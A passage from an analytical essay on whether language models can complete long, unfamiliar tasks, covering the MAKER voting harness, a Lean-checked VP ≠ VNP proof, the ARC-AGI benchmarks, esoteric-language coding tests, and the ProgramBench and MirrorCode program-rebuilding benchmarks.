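
MAKER is designed on the assumption that a model working alone will almost surely fail over so many steps, since it would need an error rate below one in 1.5 million to have an even chance of success. The harness therefore gives each move to a separate run of the model. Each run is given only the current position and returns one move and the resulting position. According to *LEAD* (2026), which studies similar methods using the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, this helps because the model never has to work from a long record that may contain its own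 earlier mistakes.

The harness then asks for the same move several times and accepts an answer once it is a set number of votes ahead. Suppose that the model gives the right move 99% of the time, that its answers are independent, and that whenever it is wrong it gives the same wrong move. If the required lead is k, the wrong move wins with probability

1 / (1 + 99ᵏ)

| Required lead | Chance that the wrong move wins | Chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves |
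|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 100 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

These numbers are illustrative, but they show why the method works so well. Requiring a lead of four takes only about four answers per move on average, and it turns a model that would usually fail within 100 moves into a system that will probably complete a million. The harness also excludes from the vote any answer that shows signs the model may have gone wrong.

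The reliability comes mostly from the harness, which divides up the work, passes the position from one run to the next and corrects errors. The model chooses each move, usually correctly, but the choices are easy. In the shortest solution, every other move takes the smallest disc one peg along in a fixed direction, and each move in between is the only legal move of any other disc, so a short conventional program could make these choices without error.

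MAKER still shows that a system built on language models can carry out a long procedure despite the models' limited ability to avoid mistakes, so this limit is not necessarily a barrier. People also rely on safeguards against mistakes, such as accountants reconciling their books and pilots using checklists, and their work isn't considered worse for it.

The method carries over to programming only if somebody can divide the job in advance into pieces that each contain everything the model needs to know. That may be hard in a large program, where a good decision about one file may depend on fifty others. Voting also requires answers that the harness can compare, but two runs may fix the same bug in different correct ways, which the harness would count as different answers. If the model reliably makes the same mistake, more votes won't correct it. For software, running tests is usually a better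 way to catch errors, and an agent doesn't need a million separate runs to do that.

### A proof with 73,000 lines

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic published a proof of VP ≠ VNP that an internal version of Claude had found. Finding it was a much harder test of long reasoning than moving discs. The conjecture, which Leslie Valiant made in 1979, concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 13 × 13 table, each is a sum of more than six billion products. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains that shortcuts make the determinant quick to calculate. The proof shows that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table.

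Anthropic's paper on VP ≠ VNP is about 70 pages long. According to kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи*, the formal version takes about 73,000 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that the formal version passed three independently written checkers. OpenAI published its own proof, also with a Lean version, about six hours after Anthropic. RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* notes that the two proofs take different approaches.

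This is very strong evidence against the claim that models can only repeat familiar procedures. Nobody had solved the problem in 47 years, so the training data contained no solution to copy. The model may still have built the proof from familiar pieces, as Dziri and colleagues thought GPT-3 did with multiplication, but mathematicians do that too. GPT-3 could not put the pieces together correctly in a longer calculation than it had seen, and here a model did so on a very large scale.

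The proof is much weaker evidence of how often models make mistakes. If Claude had written 73,000 lines without any feedback and each had a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance of a correct proof would have been less than one in 10³¹. Either its error rate was far lower or, much more plausibly, it made mistakes and fixed them. Lean makes this possible by rejecting any step that doesn't follow. In the earlier formula, this raises c, the chance of recovery, without changing ε, the chance of a mistake. The finished proof contains no record of the failed attempts, and a single success doesn't show how often the same model would fail on problems of similar difficulty.

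Few programming jobs come with a checker this thorough. Ordinary tests cover only some inputs, so a mistake can go unnoticed for thousands of steps. Even Lean, as NDTV points out, only checks that a proof establishes the formal statement someone has written. For VP ≠ VNP, that statement comes from a conjecture mathematicians had studied for decades, but with new software, working out what to state is often a large part of the job.

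## Solving unfamiliar puzzles and using unfamiliar languages

A model that works on mathematics can learn from an enormous literature and check its proofs in Lean, which catches every false step. François Chollet, an AI researcher, has argued since 2019 that ability built on so much preparation is little evidence of intelligence. He designed a series of puzzles, ARC-AGI, to test what AI systems can do without such preparation.

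### Skill and intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. A developer can give a system skill at a particular task by supplying enough training data, so a high score may mostly reflect the amount of data. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) quotes Chollet as calling intelligence a process and skill its output. If two people speak Italian equally well, but one learned it in three months and the other in ten years, we would expect the first to pick up Portuguese faster.

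Language models have trained on a great deal of public code. Chollet argues that a model that has only learned to predict text retrieves patterns from that data and interpolates between them. If so, it should do well on tasks that resemble the data and fail on tasks that don't, including some that ordinary people find easy. More data would make more tasks familiar without improving the model's ability to handle unfamiliar ones. Chollet's objection is useful because he gives a cause for the failures and predicts where they will occur.

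*On a measure of intelligence* questions whether defining intelligence as efficient learning covers everything people mean by the word, though it accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence. The prediction about unfamiliar tasks can be tested whether or not the definition is complete.

### Puzzles with coloured grids

The first version, ARC-AGI-1, came out with Chollet's paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Here is one pair from a made-up puzzle that is easier than most, with G for green, Y for yellow and dots for black:

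```
Input                Output

. . . . . . .        . . . . . . .
. G G G . . .        . G G G . . .
. G . G . G .        . G Y G . G .
. G G G . G .        . G G G . G .
. . . . . G G        . . . . . G G
```

The rule is to fill closed loops with yellow. Another pair might include a loop with a gap, which stays empty.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and Mike Knoop founded to run the tests, explains the design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising other puzzles shouldn't help, and each gives only a handful of examples, too few for ordinary statistical learning. The puzzles need no language or factual knowledge, only basic ideas such as objects and symmetry. Official scores come from private puzzles. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average, which fits the stated aim for every version to be "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*,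 2026).

In a larger study of the public puzzles, with 316 participants, people and AI systems had difficulty with different puzzles. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) takes this as a sign that AI relies on surface features. It could also just mean that different puzzles are difficult when a grid is read as a string of numbers.

The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Over the next few years, developers made language models much larger, but the models still did badly on the puzzles. In 2024, a competition entry reached 53.5% by training further on each puzzle's examples during the test. OpenAI then introduced its reasoning models o1 and o3, and in December 2024 the Foundation announced o3's result as a breakthrough. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), o3 scored 53.0% on its medium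 setting in May 2025.

Chollet was partly right, because lower loss alone did not solve ARC-AGI-1. The Foundation reports that models without written reasoning still did poorly on it in March 2026. A forecast based on loss would have been wrong for years. But the models that solved it are language models with further training, so the failure was not a permanent limit on language models.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same kind of grids and harder rules. A puzzle might need several steps, or use one shape as a symbol that determines what happens to another. The Foundation tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people and kept only those that at least two had solved. A puzzle takes people about 300 seconds on average. In May 2025, o3 scored 3.0%, but *ARC-AGI-2* says scores below 5% are generally not meaningful.

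By December 2025, ARC Prize had verified a score of 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, at $2.20 per puzzle. Claude Opus 5 reached 90.4% in 2026, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports, and 97.5% on the first version of the test. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026), Zvi quotes ARC Prize's score of 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Eighteen months earlier, models' scores had been indistinguishable from noise.

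### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grid puzzles with small games. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The first level serves as an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers avoided numbers, letters, familiar objects and conventions such as green for "go". They also rejected games that a random player could win more than once in 10,000 attempts, and deliberately made the 110 private games different from the 25 public ones.

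Ten members of the public tried each game in a test centre in San Francisco, and the Foundation kept a game if at least two of them finished every level. The Foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games refers to this test, so it doesn't imply that a typical person could solve them all. A game that each person had only a 30% chance of finishing would still pass 85% of the time. But six or more people finished many of the games, and a typical attempt took 7.4 minutes, so the games are fair examples of tasks that people can do without training.

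Scores depend on how many actions a player takes. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model takes a, the model scores roughly

(h / a)²

for that level, so twice as many actions earns 25% and ten times as many earns 1%. The baseline is now about the median of the people who finished the level. At launch it was the second-best of the ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, but the leading models scored below 1% under both rules.

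Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level contributes a fifteenth of the score and the last contributes a third. Claude Opus 4.6's launch score was 0.50%. A model would get that score by matching human efficiency on the first level of about four of the 55 games used to test commercial models and finishing no other levels.

The next models did no better. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes the Foundation's analysis of 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both stayed below 1%. A critic could have pointed to two generations of models with no progress, on a test that untrained people pass, with a diagnosis of the errors. Within months the scores looked like this:

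| Model | Date (2026) | Standard setup | With the model's reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | March | 0.20% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | before September | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own run) |
| Claude Opus 5 | before September | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | – |

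Zvi gives the November scores on the standard setup, the last of them in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

Before the launch, the Foundation had expected AI to remain less efficient than people, and thought that even a system that finished a game might need far more exploration than a person. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this was wrong. When its reasoning was kept between moves, GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This matters more than the headline score because Chollet's definition measures learning from little experience.

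It wasn't cheap. The best run cost $18,817, which is about $340 per game, while participants received about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

### What the two setups measure

The standard setup gives every model the same plain interface. After each move, a model keeps only the notes it wrote down. The adapted setup, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also keeps the hidden reasoning behind earlier moves and condenses it when it gets too long. Faisal (2026) stresses in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% came from the adapted setup.

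For GPT-6 Astra, keeping the reasoning mattered more than increasing the amount of it. The model scored 96.7% with the adapter and no extra reasoning, but only 62.7% without the adapter at the maximum reasoning setting. The runs with the adapter also cost less. The model could evidently work out the games, but without the adapter it lost track of what it had worked out or didn't write enough of it down.

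Some kinds of help would make a score meaningless. Researchers at Duke University built a harness around a few of the public games and included part of the solution in it. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a reply to OpenAI in which Chollet rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark. He accepts general settings that any customer can use and that nobody developed for ARC-AGI-3.

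By that standard the 100% is fair, and I would add that it is closer to the conditions people had.

The participants remembered their own thoughts from one move to the next, and a person who forgot everything but a few notes after each move would probably do badly too. ARC Prize still thinks a truly general system should succeed on the standard setup, which is also better for comparing models from different companies. For programming, the adapted setup matters more, since developers can use the same features when building agents.

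### General ability or training for the test

This record may mean that models have become better at unfamiliar problems in general, or that developers have trained them on so many similar puzzles that these are no longer unfamiliar.

The Foundation believes that the second happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2, whether or not anyone intended it. A developer can have a model invent and solve puzzles, train it on the reasoning behind the solutions that a program confirms, and repeat this millions of times. ARC's files store colours as numbers, such as 3 for green and 6 for magenta. One piece of evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used this code correctly in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor ARC-AGI.

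ARC-AGI-3 is harder to prepare for because its private games use different mechanics from the public ones. But its format was public before Anthropic finished Claude Opus 5, so Anthropic could have trained the model on similar games. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of interactive puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. In a Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. In one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning says this pattern is consistent with training on this kind of game, though the results don't establish what data Anthropic used.

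Deliberate preparation can greatly raise competition scores. On 4 December 2026 the Foundation announced that four teams had passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where the previous year's best was 24%. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% with open-source AI and no internet access, according to the press release *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. The best entry on ARC-AGI-3, from Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. A high score therefore doesn't require a leading commercial model, and can't by itself establish general ability. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the related concern that the benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle.

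Both readings are probably partly right. Practice on puzzle games plausibly explains some of the sudden rise, but it is hard to see how memorised tricks would let a model finish nearly every private game in half the usual number of actions. GPT-6 Astra's notes also look like problem-solving, as the model invented a compact notation for positions, rules and plans. In a separate run where it could run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, added modules for combat and moving guards, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened.

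Better evidence could come from a test in a new format that is kept secret until developers have finished training the models. If the models did about as well on it as on ARC-AGI-3, that would be evidence of general ability. A developer could also train two models that differ only in whether their training included puzzle games, and compare them on unfamiliar work of another kind. Running GPT-5.4 with the adapter would show how much of its failure in March came from the setup.

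If general progress teaches models to handle unfamiliar programming tasks, a company with an unusual in-house system can wait for better models. If models need targeted practice, someone first has to build a test and a supply of exercises for that kind of system, which may never happen.

### Chollet's criterion

Chollet's criterion is that machines will have general intelligence when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. The Foundation therefore describes its benchmarks as measuring a "residual gap" between people and AI, and builds a new benchmark when models catch up.

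This improves on observing that nobody knows of a counterexample. It requires somebody to keep looking for one, guided by a theory of what models lack, and people to confirm that the tasks are easy. As the earlier calculation showed, such a search is worth far more than a long list of ordinary tests. It has found a gap three times. The first gap lasted about five years, the second less than 18 months, and the third a little over five months if one accepts the adapted setup.

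None of the three was a permanent barrier. A new benchmark shows what current models can't do, but the criterion doesn't predict how long that will last. There is also no clear point at which the criterion is met, because designers who fail to devise such tasks might only have run out of ideas. So "nobody can" has to mean something like "a well-funded team tried for a year and couldn't".

ARC Prize doesn't claim that GPT-6 Astra is generally intelligent. It points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life, and it is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI systems that improve themselves. Such tests would be useful, but they would no longer apply Chollet's criterion, because ordinary people don't find either task easy. Meeting the criterion also wouldn't settle the question about programming, because people need years of training to do many of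 the disputed tasks.

### Programming in languages that few people use

The closest counterpart in programming is a test in a language that hardly appears in the training data. Esoteric languages, which people design as jokes or experiments, suit this purpose. Brainfuck has eight commands that move along a row of memory cells, add or subtract one, read or print a character, and repeat. The program `,[.,]` prints each character it reads until it reads a zero. Adding two ordinary numbers is much harder, because the programmer has to write the steps for turning characters into digits and carrying. A Befunge-98 program is a two-dimensional grid, and execution can move across it in any direction. Whitespace uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks, and a Shakespeare program reads like a play.

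*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested models on 80 short problems in these four languages and a fifth, Unlambda. The problems range from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. A problem counted as solved only if the program passed all six tests. In Python and JavaScript, the best models solved all 80. In the esoteric languages, no model solved more than 11.2%, and every problem solved was in the easiest quarter.

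The models had each language's documentation in the prompt. Three worked examples added 0.8 percentage points on average, which could easily be chance. The 11.2% result came from up to five rounds of feedback from an interpreter, the program that runs the code. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, most attempts failed before the program started. In a conference abstract, *EsoLang-Bench* concludes that examples in a prompt mainly activate what a model already knows and don't enable real learning.

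That conclusion didn't last. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave models the same problems in June, this time as agents. An agent worked through all 80 problems in one session, could keep files from one problem to the next, and could run its code as often as it liked. It had three chances to submit each program to hidden tests. GPT-5.4 took part in both studies:

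| Language | Public projects on GitHub | GPT-5.4, best prompting method | GPT-5.4 as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% | 100% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 100% |

Python has 684,596 projects by the same count. The last two columns are for the same model, so training for the test can't explain the difference between them. The low scores in March were mostly due to testing that failed to draw out what the models could already do. The high scores are also decent evidence that the ARC results reflect general progress, since developers have little commercial reason to train models on Brainfuck. GPT-5.4 was nearly perfect on this test but scored 0.20% on ARC-AGI-3 in the same year, so unfamiliar tasks can evidently be difficult in very different ways.

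### How the agents did it

The strongest agents often wrote Python programs that generated Brainfuck code instead of writing it directly, a technique Sharma and colleagues call metaprogramming. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.6 submitted a 1,884-byte program it had written directly, which failed. It then wrote a generator that produced a 24,500-byte program, which passed. In Python, the agent could name memory cells and reuse a routine for printing numbers, whereas writing Brainfuck directly required it to keep track of every cell itself.

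When the researchers prohibited generators, GPT-5.4 went from solving 79 Brainfuck problems to 29, and Opus 4.6 from 64 to 27. Generators written in JavaScript or Rust worked about as well as those in Python in most cases. To write a working generator, an agent must know what the target commands do, though it can then work in a familiar language instead of fully learning the new one. Programmers write compilers for the same reason. Even without generators, GPT-5.4 solved 36% of the Brainfuck problems, against 6.2% in the earlier study.

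Weaker models benefited much less. GPT-5.4 averaged 99.7% across the four languages, while Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 24.7% and Kimi K2.5 averaged 11.3%. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses popular Python projects, all six agents in the study scored within 6.6 points of each other. A good score on familiar work is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will handle an unfamiliar language.

Sharma and colleagues also tried to pass on the strategy. Given a written description of it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still solved only 12 Brainfuck problems. Given a small library of working Python helpers, with no solutions to the problems, it solved 64. Haiku went only from 4 to 7. Sharma and colleagues note in their online summary that extra runs of the interpreter helped only the agents that could already use the feedback. A sufficiently capable model can close the gap with an interpreter and a place to keep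 files, and general progress seems to make models capable enough.

### People and realistic languages

Neither study compares the models with programmers, which makes the models' failures hard to interpret. Many good programmers would struggle to write a longest-increasing-subsequence program in Brainfuck after reading the manual, especially with only five rounds of feedback. The drop in scores from Python to a language like Brainfuck combines the effects of how rarely the language appears in training data and how awkward it is to use. Sharma and Chopra argue that rarity matters most, because models do well on very hard problems in familiar forms. They accept that proving this would take a controlled experiment, such as an invented language that some models see in training and others don't.

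The problems were also standard exercises, so only the language was new. Companies' in-house languages are a more practical case. They are usually less awkward than Brainfuck but have much longer manuals. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026) describes an agent for such languages that browses the manual by chapter, searches it by meaning, and runs small pieces of code to check its understanding. Searching by meaning matters because newcomers often don't know the language's term for what they need.

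A fair test of Chollet's argument would use a newly invented language about as rich as Python, with a manual, an interpreter and problems that aren't textbook exercises. Programmers and agents would get the same materials and the same few days. If most of the programmers succeeded and the best agents kept failing through several generations of models, that would be much stronger evidence of a barrier than any results so far from esoteric languages.

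## Rebuilding a whole program from its behaviour

The esoteric-language problems were textbook exercises, so an agent that could handle the language had little left to design. Someone writing a large program has to choose data structures, divide the code into parts, and keep thousands of lines consistent. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can do this by giving them working programs and asking for replacements that behave the same way. None of the nine models tested fully replaced any of the 200 programs.

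### How ProgramBench works

Yang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, made each task from an open-source project:

1. An agent compiles the project's source code into an executable, a file that a computer can run but that people can't easily read.
2. With the source code still in view, the agent writes tests that run the executable on many inputs and record what it does. It checks which lines of the source the tests reach, then writes more tests to reach the others. A filter removes any test that the original program fails or that a dummy program passes.
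3. The team takes away the source code and the tests. What remains is the executable, its user documentation, and files that a solver couldn't make for itself, such as sample images.
4. The agent under test writes a new program, in any language, with a script that builds it. It has no internet access. It can run the original but can't open the file, so it can't work backwards from the machine code.
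5. The hidden tests compare the new program's behaviour with the original's. The task counts as solved only if every test passes.

One of the programs is jq, a tool for processing data in the JSON format. An agent that wants to know how jq sorts a list containing a number, some text and an empty value can simply try it:

```
$ echo '[2, "b", null, "a"]' | jq -c 'sort'
[null,2,"a","b"]
```

The replacement has to put items in the same order as the original program does. The agent can check any detail like this by probing the original, but it has to think of checking it. In an interview for Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* (2026), Yang calls this a test of curiosity, because an agent that hasn't probed enough will fail however good it is at engineering.

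The programs range from 212 lines of code to 2.7 million, with a median of 8,635. The smallest are simple terminal utilities, and the largest include FFmpeg, which converts audio and video, and the PHP language interpreter. There are 248,853 tests in all, with a median of 770 per program. Each agent could take up to 1,000 steps over six hours. All nine models ran in the same deliberately simple harness, mini-SWE-agent, with their developers' default settings.

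The agent that wrote the tests could read the source code, but the agent that has to pass them can't. If a program does something odd with one rare input, the first agent can find the line responsible, while the second has to come across that input by chance. Yang and colleagues audited all the tasks and found no test that used a command or option missing from the documentation. But the company Vetto reports in *ProgramBench Vetted* that its own audit found duplicated tests, faulty environments, exploitable scoring and unfair requirements, and it built 50 new tasks with more checks. A few impossible tests would prevent anyone from getting a perfect score on some programs.

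### The first results

Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks. Six of the other models didn't reach 95% on any task.

The main score is harsh because one failed test fails the whole replacement, just as one error fails a long answer under exact-match scoring. If a replacement has an independent 99% chance of passing each of 770 tests, it has a 0.04% chance of passing them all. At 99.9% per test, that chance rises to 46%.

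The project's website, ProgramBench (2026), defends the rule. Every program has some very easy tests, such as whether it prints its help text, so the average share of tests passed would overstate the models' ability. Even a 95% threshold is loose, because a replacement for one program, which has 14,645 tests, could fail more than 700 of them and still qualify. A single failure can also reveal a serious fault. These are good reasons to use the strict score when deciding whether a model can build a program, but they aren't reasons to expect a score of zero to last.

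*ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) found a similar gap on a different kind of task. Agents built 17 web products through a series of 241 feature requests, and another agent then tested the finished products with 544 test plans. The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the plans, but at most 65% of their builds passed every plan. This gap is unsurprising, because with an average of 32 plans per product, independent failures at a 2% rate would leave about 52% of builds passing every plan. The gap was also closing, as the share of builds on the public products that passed every plan rose from 3% to 53% over three releases of one model family.

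Yang and colleagues argue that their time and step limits didn't hold the models back, because agents chose to submit their work in 98.1% of runs. Only 1.9% ran out of time, and a single run used all its steps. More time by itself would therefore have changed little, but the agents may have submitted work they could have improved. GPT-5.4 made 16 calls per task on average, at a cost of 33 cents, and typically wrote almost all of its code in a single step. In 39.5% of its runs it never went back to change an existing file.

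### Whether a shared ranking reveals a limit

The same programs tended to be hard for all the models. Every model did better on small tools such as fzf, which searches a list as the user types, than on FFmpeg or PHP. Yang and colleagues took this to mean that some tasks are intrinsically harder than others.

The common ranking might reflect a limit in something the three companies' models share, such as their basic design. If so, better models of the same kind would go on failing in the same places.

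This doesn't follow. Suppose that a model with ability *a* has the following chance of success on a task of difficulty *d*:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − d)))

Here are four made-up models and three made-up tasks:

| Model's ability | Small tool (d = 0) | Medium program (d = 3) | Large program (d = 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 95% | 50% |
| 9 | 99.99% | 99.8% | 95% |

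The tasks rank in the same order for every model, yet the large program goes from nearly hopeless to nearly routine, so there is no limit. If there were one, the last column might stop at 5% while the other two kept rising. You can only see that by following the same task through several generations of models, so a ranking of nine models from one spring can't show whether progress on a task has stopped.

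The ranking can also be explained by how much work each program takes. FFmpeg, for example, handles a huge number of formats, and each one adds work. Yang's team rates the difficulty of its tasks by lines of code and number of dependencies (other software that a program relies on), without looking at any model's results. SQLite, PHP and the small C compiler tinycc are rated near the top, and people would probably agree that these are harder than fzf. A ranking that differed from people's would be more interesting, as with the ARC puzzles, where people and AI systems had trouble with different items. If models reliably failed on programs that people found easy to rebuild, that would at least suggest a weakness specific to models, though it might be temporary.

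Results also vary too much between runs for a single run to be a good measure of any one program. In *Thoughts on ProgramBench Part 1*, Cheng (2026) ran a DeepSeek model five times on bedtools2, a set of genetics tools, and the model passed between 0% and 24% of the tests. On doxygen, a documentation generator, it passed between 0% and 34%. The zeros came from code that didn't compile, so one small mistake could move a program from the middle of the ranking to the bottom.

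### How the scores changed

The zero lasted about a week. Lieret (2026), in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh*, announced that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had fully replaced cmatrix, a program that fills a terminal with falling characters like those in the film *The Matrix*. It did so at two different reasoning settings, writing in C at one and in Python at the other. cmatrix is one of the easiest tasks, so this was a small success, but the rest of the leaderboard from 11 May is more informative:

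| GPT-5.5's reasoning setting | Fully solved | At least 95% of tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0% | 1.5% |
| High | 0.5% | 5.0% |
| Extra high | 0.5% | 13.5% |

With the same model, harness and tasks, raising the effort setting took GPT-5.5 from 3 nearly finished programs to 27. Opus 4.7 gained less from its extra-high setting, going from 3.0% to 4.5%. The original nine models all ran at default settings, so some of their failure was probably also due to the effort setting.

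The evaluation company Vals AI has since run ProgramBench itself, at each model's maximum effort, counting only fully solved tasks. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) gives that model 2%, and its *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives the successor 7%, with a standard error of 1.8 points. Secondary reports put Claude Fable 5.2 at 19% in Vals AI's run for November, and Claude Opus 5.5 at 70.5% for October on the looser measure, which counts tasks where at least 95% of tests pass. These last two figures are less secure because they don't come directly from the organisations that ran the tests.

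| Model | When (2026) | Fully solved | At least 95% of tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, default | May | 0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | May | 0.5% | 13.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 (Vals AI) | June | 2% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Vals AI) | September | 7% | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (secondary report) | October | – | 70.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Vals AI, secondary report) | November | 19% | – |

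The two columns measure very different things, so 70.5% followed by 19% does not show a decline. Within each column the direction is clear. On 200 tasks, 7% is 14 programs and 19% is 38, a much bigger difference than chance would produce.

The 2% result for Fable 5 may have come from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's safeguards could pass prompts they flagged to that model, and a chart in *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, shows this happening at a rate of 100% on ProgramBench. If it also happened in Vals AI's run, some of the apparent jump from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 came from testing the intended model instead of Opus 4.8.

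These results show that language models can replace a whole program, but they are weaker evidence about the largest ones. If the 70.5% is right, it covers 141 of the 200 programs. Only about 100 of the 200 are at or below the median of 8,635 lines, so roughly 40 or more of the 141 must be larger than that. But the other 59 could easily include FFmpeg, SQLite and PHP, and the total could rise whether or not scores on those three improved. In May, Yang guessed that a model would fully solve 80% of the tasks in a year to a year and a half, and suspected that the remainder would form a long tail. Finding out whether that tail contains a barrier would require published scores for each program and each model.

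### MirrorCode and much larger budgets

Epoch AI and METR built a similar benchmark, *MirrorCode*, but took a different approach to cost. Rein (2026) announced preliminary results in April, a month before ProgramBench came out. The finished version has 25 target programs, from Unix utilities to interpreters and bioinformatics software. As in ProgramBench, an agent can run the original program but can't see its source or use the internet, and the replacement has to match the original's output exactly, including on tests the agent never sees.

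Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* explains that many coding benchmarks stop a model after it has spent $1 to $10, even on work that would take a person weeks. One of the largest MirrorCode runs cost $2,600, and the agent worked for 19 days without human help.

The best-documented case is gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees that has about 16,000 lines of Go code and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best rebuilt versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only on an unusual case in a rarely used command for editing dates attached to a tree.

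ProgramBench's rule counts gotree as a failure. That failure would also matter for Marcus's wager about bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines, but it would probably make no difference to a biologist who wants to use the toolkit.

The same model, Opus 4.7, fully solved none of the tasks on ProgramBench, where it spent an average of $3.81 per task. It spent about 66 times as much on gotree. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, it solved 56% of MirrorCode's tasks at launch, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 32%. Taken separately, the two benchmarks would lead to opposite conclusions about whether Opus 4.7 can usually rebuild programs.

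Budget can't be the whole explanation, because the benchmarks also use different programs and harnesses, and Epoch AI confirmed that each target gives a solver enough information. The evidence for budget is better where only the effort changed, as with GPT-5.5's three settings. Epoch AI also said in April, in a statement reproduced in axisofordinary's *Links for 2026-04-12* (2026), that models were still making progress on the harder tasks when they reached their token limits, and that Claude Opus 4.6 would plausibly have rebuilt Pkl, a configuration language from Apple, with a larger budget. The claim about Pkl is a forecast, but a run that was cut off while the agent was still improving is not evidence of a limit on what the agent can do.

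Of the 25 programs in MirrorCode, 17 had at least one perfect run and four more had a run that scored over 99%, according to the benchmark's paper, as quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 466*. Gotree must be one of those four. No run scored over 99% on the remaining four programs. The Decoder reports that no model solved any of the tasks in the largest category, but the paper describes models successfully rebuilding large programs. Most likely, the paper counts near-perfect replacements as successes and the chart The Decoder used doesn't.

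Line count is only a rough guide to difficulty here, as it is in ProgramBench. Clark lists Pkl at 61,000 lines and qsv_select at 87,000. But qsv_select only picks out and reorders columns in a table, so most of those lines presumably belong to the larger toolkit it comes from. It would be very misleading to describe success on that task as rebuilding an 87,000-line program.

Epoch AI now keeps a leaderboard for a harder version, which drops the small programs. Each of the 15 remaining programs must be rebuilt in two languages, usually Go and Ada, and Ada is much less common in public code. A model gets three attempts at each of the 30 tasks, with up to 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt. The score is the average rate of perfect solutions, so it can't be compared with the 56% from the launch. Epoch AI still describes the benchmark as not fully solved. The seven-day limit is shorter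 than the 19 days of that one long run, so failures on the largest programs might still partly reflect the time limit.

### A C compiler written by agents

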